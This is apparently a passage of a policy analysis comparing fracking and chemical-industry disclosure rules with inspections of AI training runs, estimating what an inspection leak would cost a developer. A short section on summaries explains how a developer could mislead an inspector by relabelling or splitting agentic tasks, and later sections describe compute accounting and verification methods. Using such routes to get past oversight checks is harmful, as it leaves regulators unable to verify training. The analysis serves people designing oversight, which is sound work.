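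Publication also seems to have discouraged experimentation. Fetter and colleagues classed a well as experimental if its mixture didn't fit any cluster among the previous 1,000 wells. The share of experimental wells fell from 6.6% before publication to 3.8% afterwards. Among the most productive quarter of operators it fell from 10.3% to 3.5%, while other operators followed their experiments about ten times as often. An operator has less reason to pay for a trial if its competitors can read the result.

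This finding rests on very few experiments. The most productive operators ran 11 in the seven months before publication and 27 in the 37 months after it. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, reported a fall from 15% to 5.7%, so the size of the effect depends on details of the method. Companies also tend to experiment less as a technology matures, and seven months is a short time in which to see whether experimentation was already declining. Steck lists the paper as under revision for an economics journal, so it has not finished peer review.

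Recipes could also spread through contractors. Operators hire them to help design and carry out the fracturing, and one contractor may work for several operators. When two operators used the same contractor, their mixtures were 0.10 more alike, nearly eight times the shift that Fetter and colleagues associate with publication. In that comparison, which covers only wells with an identified contractor, mixtures were slightly less alike when the earlier one was visible. This weakens the evidence for copying, though the link between visible recipes and output still held among the largest operators, which probably design their own mixtures. AI developers share suppliers too, so some of what they would lose by disclosure may already have reached their competitors.

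The order of events in Pennsylvania matters even more for AI inspections. The state already had the recipes during the months when operators were experimenting at the higher rate, so the harm the study finds came from publishing them. The study can't show whether reporting to the state had already discouraged some experiments, because the researchers have no complete record from before reporting began.

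### What the operators still withheld

The rules let fracking operators withhold chemicals they declared proprietary. Most states with disclosure rules direct operators to FracFocus, an industry-backed online register. Of more than 39,000 FracFocus reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed, 70% withheld at least one chemical, according to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*.

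*Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) examined 96,449 FracFocus forms from March 2011 to April 2015. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reports that companies withheld 16.5% of ingredients on forms filed from 2013 onwards, up from 11% in the EPA's analysis of 2011 to 2013. Konschnik had expected companies to grow more comfortable with disclosure as more states adopted FracFocus.

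A fracturing fluid contains several commercial products, each with its own ingredients. When companies listed all the chemicals in the fluid without saying which product each came from, the withholding rate fell by more than 75%, which would reduce the 16.5% rate to about 4%. A pooled list shows what went into the well without revealing any one product's formula, so much of what companies were protecting was apparently the link between product and ingredient. Companies that chose the pooled list may already have been more open, in which case the format explains only part of the drop.

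An AI regulator could borrow this idea. A developer that objects to disclosing how much text it licensed from each publisher might accept reporting the total across all of them. The total would still help an official understand the data mixture without showing competitors which archives were worth buying.

Fracking companies now publish some of the ingredients used in nearly every well, but after years of disclosure they still withhold others as trade secrets. *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemical Disclosure Policy and Data Analysis* found that the share of wells with publicly disclosed ingredients rose from about zero to 95%. Underhill et al. (2024) found that the weight of chemicals withheld as trade secrets rose from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 2.96 billion in 2022. Some of this growth probably reflects larger wells, since the median Pennsylvania well used 4.8 million gallons of fluid in 2010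 and 8.5 million in 2015.

### Chemical companies and the EPA

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must generally notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, the production process, the expected volume and uses, and any test data the company has. The company can mark any of this as confidential. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, gives the EPA's estimate that about 95% of these notices contained some information marked as confidential.

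The 95% figure counts every notice with at least one confidential item, so it doesn't show how much information companies hid. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, says that under the old law companies claimed confidentiality for half or more of all the information they submitted, including more than a fifth of health and safety studies.

The EPA could challenge these claims but didn't have the staff to do so often. An official told GAO that the agency challenged about 14 claims a year and that companies withdrew nearly all of them. The EPA picked claims that looked both inappropriate and important, mainly those covering health and safety studies, so the high withdrawal rate may not hold for other claims. Still, it suggests that companies made some claims simply because nobody was likely to question them. A 1992 EPA study also found extensive problems with inappropriate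 claims.

Industry representatives told GAO that companies would not object to having to renew their claims, provided that at least five years or so had passed, because information that deserved protection when they filed it might no longer need it.

In 2016, Congress amended the law to require companies to justify most of their claims and the EPA to review them. The EPA generally reviews every claim to hide a chemical's identity, plus every fourth submission that contains other claims, and it publishes its decisions.

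| Decisions published by | Approved in full | Denied in full | Partly approved | Share denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 523 | 5 | 34 | 1% |
| January 2021 | 882 | 602 | 97 | 38% |
| Latest count | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 28% |

The first row comes from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*, the second from EPA's *Statistics TSCA CBI Review Program*, and the third from a later EPA count. In that later count, claims had failed at least in part in 39% of the cases decided, and companies had withdrawn all their claims in another 573 cases. A denial doesn't prove that the information was worthless to competitors, since a company may have had a real secret and justified it badly. But many companies evidently could not, or did not bother to, support their claims.

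The EPA did, however, approve 61% of the claims in full, so the records don't suggest that corporate secrecy claims are mostly unjustified. They also don't show whether companies make fewer claims now than in 2005, because GAO counted notices that contained a claim, while the EPA counted decisions.

The denial rate also depends on the reviewer. The share of claims found defensible fell from 99% to 62% in a year and a half, which is hard to explain unless the EPA's standards or the mix of cases changed. EDF had complained about the early reviews, in which the agency approved 97.8% of claims at least in part and gave the same one-sentence reason 608 times. A regulator that accepted any justification AI developers gave for their claims would learn nothing from asking.

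### Software security

Security researchers have long pressed software companies to be more open. The companies mainly argued that hiding how a system works protects it, an idea critics call security by obscurity. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how the security profession came to reject this idea despite significant pressure from industry. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder. But relying on hiding gives developers a false sense of safety, and attackers can find a flaw whether or not anyone publishes it.

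Researchers now routinely publish the weaknesses they find, usually after telling the developer privately and allowing time for a repair. Some companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

The code itself also became more open without crippling the industry. Most software now includes some open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. Hall and colleagues point out that companies back many of the projects with the most contributors, even though their competitors can use the results. These companies presumably gain more from the shared work than they lose by helping a rival.

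This is weaker evidence about trade secrets than the fracking study. Hall and colleagues argue from experience and do not measure how openness affected profits or spending on new products. Companies also chose which code to publish, so they could hold back whatever gave them an edge, whereas a disclosure law takes that choice away. And the objection to openness in security was mostly about attackers, but secrecy can fail to stop attackers and still keep competitors behind.

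Even the security benefits are conditional. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the problems promptly. Disclosures about AI training would likewise do little good if nobody with the necessary skill read them.

### Where AI differs

Competitors can use a fracking recipe more easily than a training recipe. An operator that liked a competitor's mixture could buy the chemicals and pump them into its next well. An AI developer would have to pay for a training run, and some methods only help developers with very large clusters. Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders are an exception because a competitor could use a copy immediately.

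Pennsylvania's operators could also see which recipes worked, since they could look up each well's output as well as its ingredients and had thousands of wells to compare. An AI developer releases a few models a year, and competitors can't tell from a benchmark score which of hundreds of training choices produced it. Copying should therefore be slower in AI for the same amount of disclosure. The Pennsylvania reports also listed the concentration of each disclosed chemical in each well, which is far more detail than California requires in its data summaries.

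AI methods also go out of date sooner. Even in fracking, a recipe's similarity to good recipes from the previous six months predicted output somewhat better than its similarity to those from the previous two years. AI developers seem to expect their methods to stay valuable for about six months to a year, so the five-year interval that chemical companies accepted would protect most AI secrets long after they stopped mattering. Delaying publication by a year might remove most of the commercial harm, but it would also make the information less useful to the public, because developers may have replaced the model by then.

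Between 32 and 35 operators fractured wells in Pennsylvania each year from 2011 to 2014, while only a handful of companies compete to build the most capable AI model. A lead or a competitor's secret is probably worth more in such a small field. If so, the fall in experiments among the best operators is the part of the fracking evidence that best supports AI companies' case against publishing full recipes.

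Claims are also much easier to police when few companies make them. The EPA's latest count is 25,027 cases subject to review, and the agency had told GAO that it lacked the resources to challenge claims in large numbers. A regulator of the leading AI developers would oversee so few companies that a small expert staff could read every claim and ask for the reasons behind it.

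## What would a leak from an inspection cost a developer?

Suppose a regulator lets a developer train a new model on condition that the run includes no agentic RL. The developer declares that it complied, and an inspector comes to check. Only a handful of companies would need such visits, but each visit would show some of a company's methods to outsiders. The company's potential loss depends on how much the inspector has to see and what a rival could do with that information if it leaked.

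### What the inspector needs and what a rival could use

| Recipe element | What the inspector needs | What a rival could use | Sensitivity of what the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages | A list of stages and each one's share of compute | The settings for each stage and the records of failed runs | Low for a released model, higher for an unreleased one |
| RL environments | Task categories, the tools available to the model, and episode length (the number of steps in one attempt) | The tasks, the simulated software and the exact number of tasks of each kind | Low for a summary, high for the files |
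| Reward design | Whether graders score a single answer or the result of many actions | The graders' code, including the fixes against cheating | Low for a description, high for the code |
| Data mixture | Whether the data includes examples of multi-step work with tools, and roughly how much | Exact proportions, filters and the prompts for synthetic data | Low |
| Hyperparameters | The maximum length of an attempt | Learning rates, batch sizes and limits on updates | Low |
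| Architecture | Nothing | The full design | None |

Each stage's share of compute shows the inspector how much RL the run included, but not what kind. A developer might use 30% of its compute for RL, all of it on mathematics problems that the model answers without tools. Tool access and episode length distinguish this from agentic training, in which a model might make 80 calls to a code editor before submitting anything.

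A model can also learn to use tools by imitating examples, so without knowing the data mixture, the inspector couldn't tell whether a model that handles tools well had learned from permitted examples or from forbidden RL.

Anthropic already lets outsiders see a lot while keeping its architecture private. In October 2026, it gave six METR employees access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could not see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

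Inspections become difficult when the inspector needs information that the developer wants to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a privacy problem and say it applies to architecture, training details and datasets. In agentic RL, nearly all of the conflict is over environments and graders.

### When a summary hides the answer

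RL environments are the best evidence of agentic training and probably also the most sensitive part of the recipe. A developer that wanted to mislead an inspector could summarise 60-step software repairs as "coding", or split a long task into short pieces and report the length of each piece. Even an honest summary depends on judgement, such as whether a mathematics problem solved with a calculator counts as tool use. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar weakness in restricted access to datasets. An evaluator who can only ask whether a dataset contains a particular item may find a copyright violation, but probably can't find harmful material they didn't think to ask about.

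The inspector could instead read a random sample of the actual tasks on site, without taking copies. If 2% of the tasks were agentic, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 a task, a rival could commission 150 comparable tasks for $30,000 to $300,000, so even a leak of the whole sample would do little harm. The graders would need more care, because a clever fix against cheating could work on thousands of tasks.

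Sampling works only if the developer's list of tasks is complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to look for missing work, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, the inspector checks it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The accounts would have to be precise to rule out hidden RL. DeepSeek's RL for R1 cost about a twentieth as much as the base model, so a developer that left 5% of its chip-hours unexplained could hide a whole round of RL.

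To check that the register is accurate, the inspector could re-run part of the declared training and compare the result with the declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines this with checks on the data and code, because a false declaration could also produce the right result. Re-running would require access to the code, so Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

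A program could also read the files in the inspector's place. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models in trusted execution environments, protected parts of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved. The developer and the inspector could agree on a program that goes through the record of every RL attempt and reports only the total number of steps and tool calls, so a rival could steal only those totals from the inspector. The records would still have to be genuine, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government. They expect most verification methods to need years of development, but think physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

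### What developers already show outsiders

Developers have recently let outside evaluators see much of what this inspector would want. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says evaluators receive source code, training data and partly trained versions of its models, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look at OpenAI's largest RL run. Six people from Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, will spend four months inside the company. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the six will see the results of RL runs, including rewards and the available records of the model's reasoning.

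OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold information to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have about as much access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and simulation tools.

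These agreements suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic consider the risk of a leak acceptable when they choose the evaluators and set the terms. The agreements are weaker evidence about a government inspector, whom the companies wouldn't choose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead.

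Both companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's protocols, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods.

### An upper bound on the cost

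A rough formula gives the most that a developer should expect to lose to one rival:

upper bound = chance of a leak × rival's compute spending over the lead time × (annual algorithmic progress ^ lead time in years − 1)

If algorithmic progress makes recipes three times as efficient each year, a recipe that is three months ahead lets each chip do the work of 3^0.25, or about 1.32, chips running a rival's current recipe. A rival that spends $10 billion a year on compute spends $2.5 billion in three months. The leaked recipe would make that compute worth $3.29 billion to the rival, a gain of $790 million. If the chance of a leak is 1%, the expected loss is $7.9 million.

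These inputs are illustrative. Ten billion dollars is about half of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. Threefold progress is the best-known estimate for pretraining, sixty is MIRI's much-disputed average for how fast followers catch up, and six is in between. Nobody has measured how often inspections of AI companies leak, so the 1% is a guess.

| Lead time | Progress of 3× a year | Progress of 6× a year | Progress of 60× a year |
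|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.8 million | $1.3 million | $3.4 million |
| 3 months | $7.9 million | $14 million | $45 million |
| 6 months | $37 million | $72 million | $337 million |
| 12 months | $200 million | $500 million | $5.9 billion |

Lead time affects the bound most. Doubling it from three months to six raises the bound 4.6-fold at the threefold rate of progress, because the rival gains more from each dollar and has longer to spend. Doubling the chance of a leak or the rival's spending doubles the bound, and doubling the rate of progress from threefold to sixfold raises it 1.8-fold. But the chance of a leak is the least certain input. At threefold progress and a three-month lead, the bound is $0.8 million if the chance is 0.1% and $79 million if it is 10%.

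The largest figure in the table is hard to believe, because such fast catch-up implies a much shorter lead than a year.

Epoch AI's estimates can be used to check these figures. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about 10% of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, much of which a competitor could avoid if it knew what worked. If a rival spending $10 billion a year on research computing could skip everything but final training runs for three months, it would save $2.25 billion, and a 1% chance of that has an expected value of $22.5 million. No leak would let a rival stop research entirely, so the true figure should be well below this.

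### Why the real loss is probably smaller

The formula assumes that the rival gets the full advantage for the whole lead time, but the rival would have been improving its own methods anyway. If it would have caught up steadily over the three months without the leak, the average advantage is less than half the initial one, and the bound falls from $7.9 million to $3.8 million at threefold progress.

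The formula also assumes that the rival can use the recipe immediately on all its chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. Chips already running a training run may gain nothing until the next run begins. The extra effective compute also provides only part of what makes a model good, and a rival might not have been willing to pay full price for it.

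A partial leak would cost even less. If the inspector's notes reveal a tenth of the advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale so that gains from different methods add up, the multiplier at threefold progress is 3^0.025, or about 1.028. The bound then falls from $7.9 million to $0.7 million. At sixtyfold progress it falls from $45 million to $2.7 million. A list of task categories and episode lengths would probably reveal less than a tenth.

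Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important insights are short enough to leak in a casual conversation. An inspector's summary is therefore most sensitive when it covers a model trained by a method that rivals don't yet know works, as was the case with o1 before its release.

The bound can also be too low because it covers only one rival and one inspection. If a leak reached three rivals of the same size, the total would be three times as large, and ten inspections, each with a 1% chance of a leak, have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. The formula also sets the owner's loss equal to the rival's gain, but a company that lost first place because of a leak could lose customers worth far more than the rival saves on chips.

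### Staff, suppliers and customers

Leaks that would happen anyway lower the bound further. If a method already has a 30% chance of leaking through staff or suppliers before it loses its value, a separate 1% chance of a leak from an inspection raises the total chance by 0.7 percentage points, so the bound falls from $7.9 million to $5.5 million.

Developers may already face a large risk of leaks through departing employees. Suppose 300 employees know a method and one in ten leaves for a competitor each year. Seven or eight would then take it to a competitor within three months. These figures are invented, but the movement of researchers between the leading companies makes them plausible. The six METR employees at Anthropic are a small addition to a group of 300. For comparison, $7.9 million would pay for six months of garden leave for about 16 researchers who earn $1 million a year.

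The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about people. They judged that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or mistakes in security settings, but the study did not count actual leaks. In 2024 Aschenbrenner claimed that going to San Francisco parties and looking through office windows was enough to learn the leading companies' secrets. If he was right, inspectors would have added little to the risk then. They would add relatively more at a company that followed his advice and closed those routes.

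In one respect, inspectors pose a greater risk than their number alone suggests. Developers often divide knowledge among teams so that few people know a whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the most important principle for protecting it. An inspector who reviews every stage of a run could know more of the recipe than most of the engineers who worked on it. A regulator can reduce this danger by assigning different stages to different inspectors, though someone still has to compare their findings.

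Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An organisation that inspects several developers could hold secrets from all of them, which would make it a more valuable target than its size suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors non-public information such as compute accounts, but warns that deeper access could expose valuable intellectual property to theft. If inspectors take only a short written conclusion off the premises, thieves have much less to steal from them.

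Product access matters less in this comparison because the inspected model may not be on sale yet. Once it is, rivals would learn almost nothing new from the inspector's list of task categories.

### Why secrecy could become more valuable

The bound would rise if developers published less, because rivals would take longer to find the same methods. At threefold progress, doubling the lead time from three months to six raises the bound from $7.9 million to $37 million. Products may also reveal less. Shlegeris expects AI companies to sell more finished applications, partly because they earn higher margins, and users of these applications can't be sure what the underlying model is doing.

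AI systems that do research inside one company could increase both the rate of progress and the lead time. If a company's own models helped it improve methods much faster than its rivals could, three months of secrets would contain far more progress than they do now. The company could also delay its releases, leaving rivals fewer products to study. With a six-month lead and sixtyfold progress, the bound is $337 million. The same conditions strengthen the case for inspection, because Shlegeris expects inside information to matter most for safety when companies are most secretive.

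If compute grew more slowly, methods would matter more to competition. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and they put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. At those rates, a rival could make up for a threefold disadvantage in methods with about eight months of growth in compute. If compute grew by only 50% a year, the same rival would need about 2.7 years.

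The formula wouldn't reflect this change, since it values extra effective compute at the price of chips. A developer that can't buy more chips, because of a shortage or export controls, might pay much more than that for a better recipe. But researchers also need chips for experiments, so slower growth in compute would probably slow the discovery of new methods too, leaving fewer new secrets to steal.
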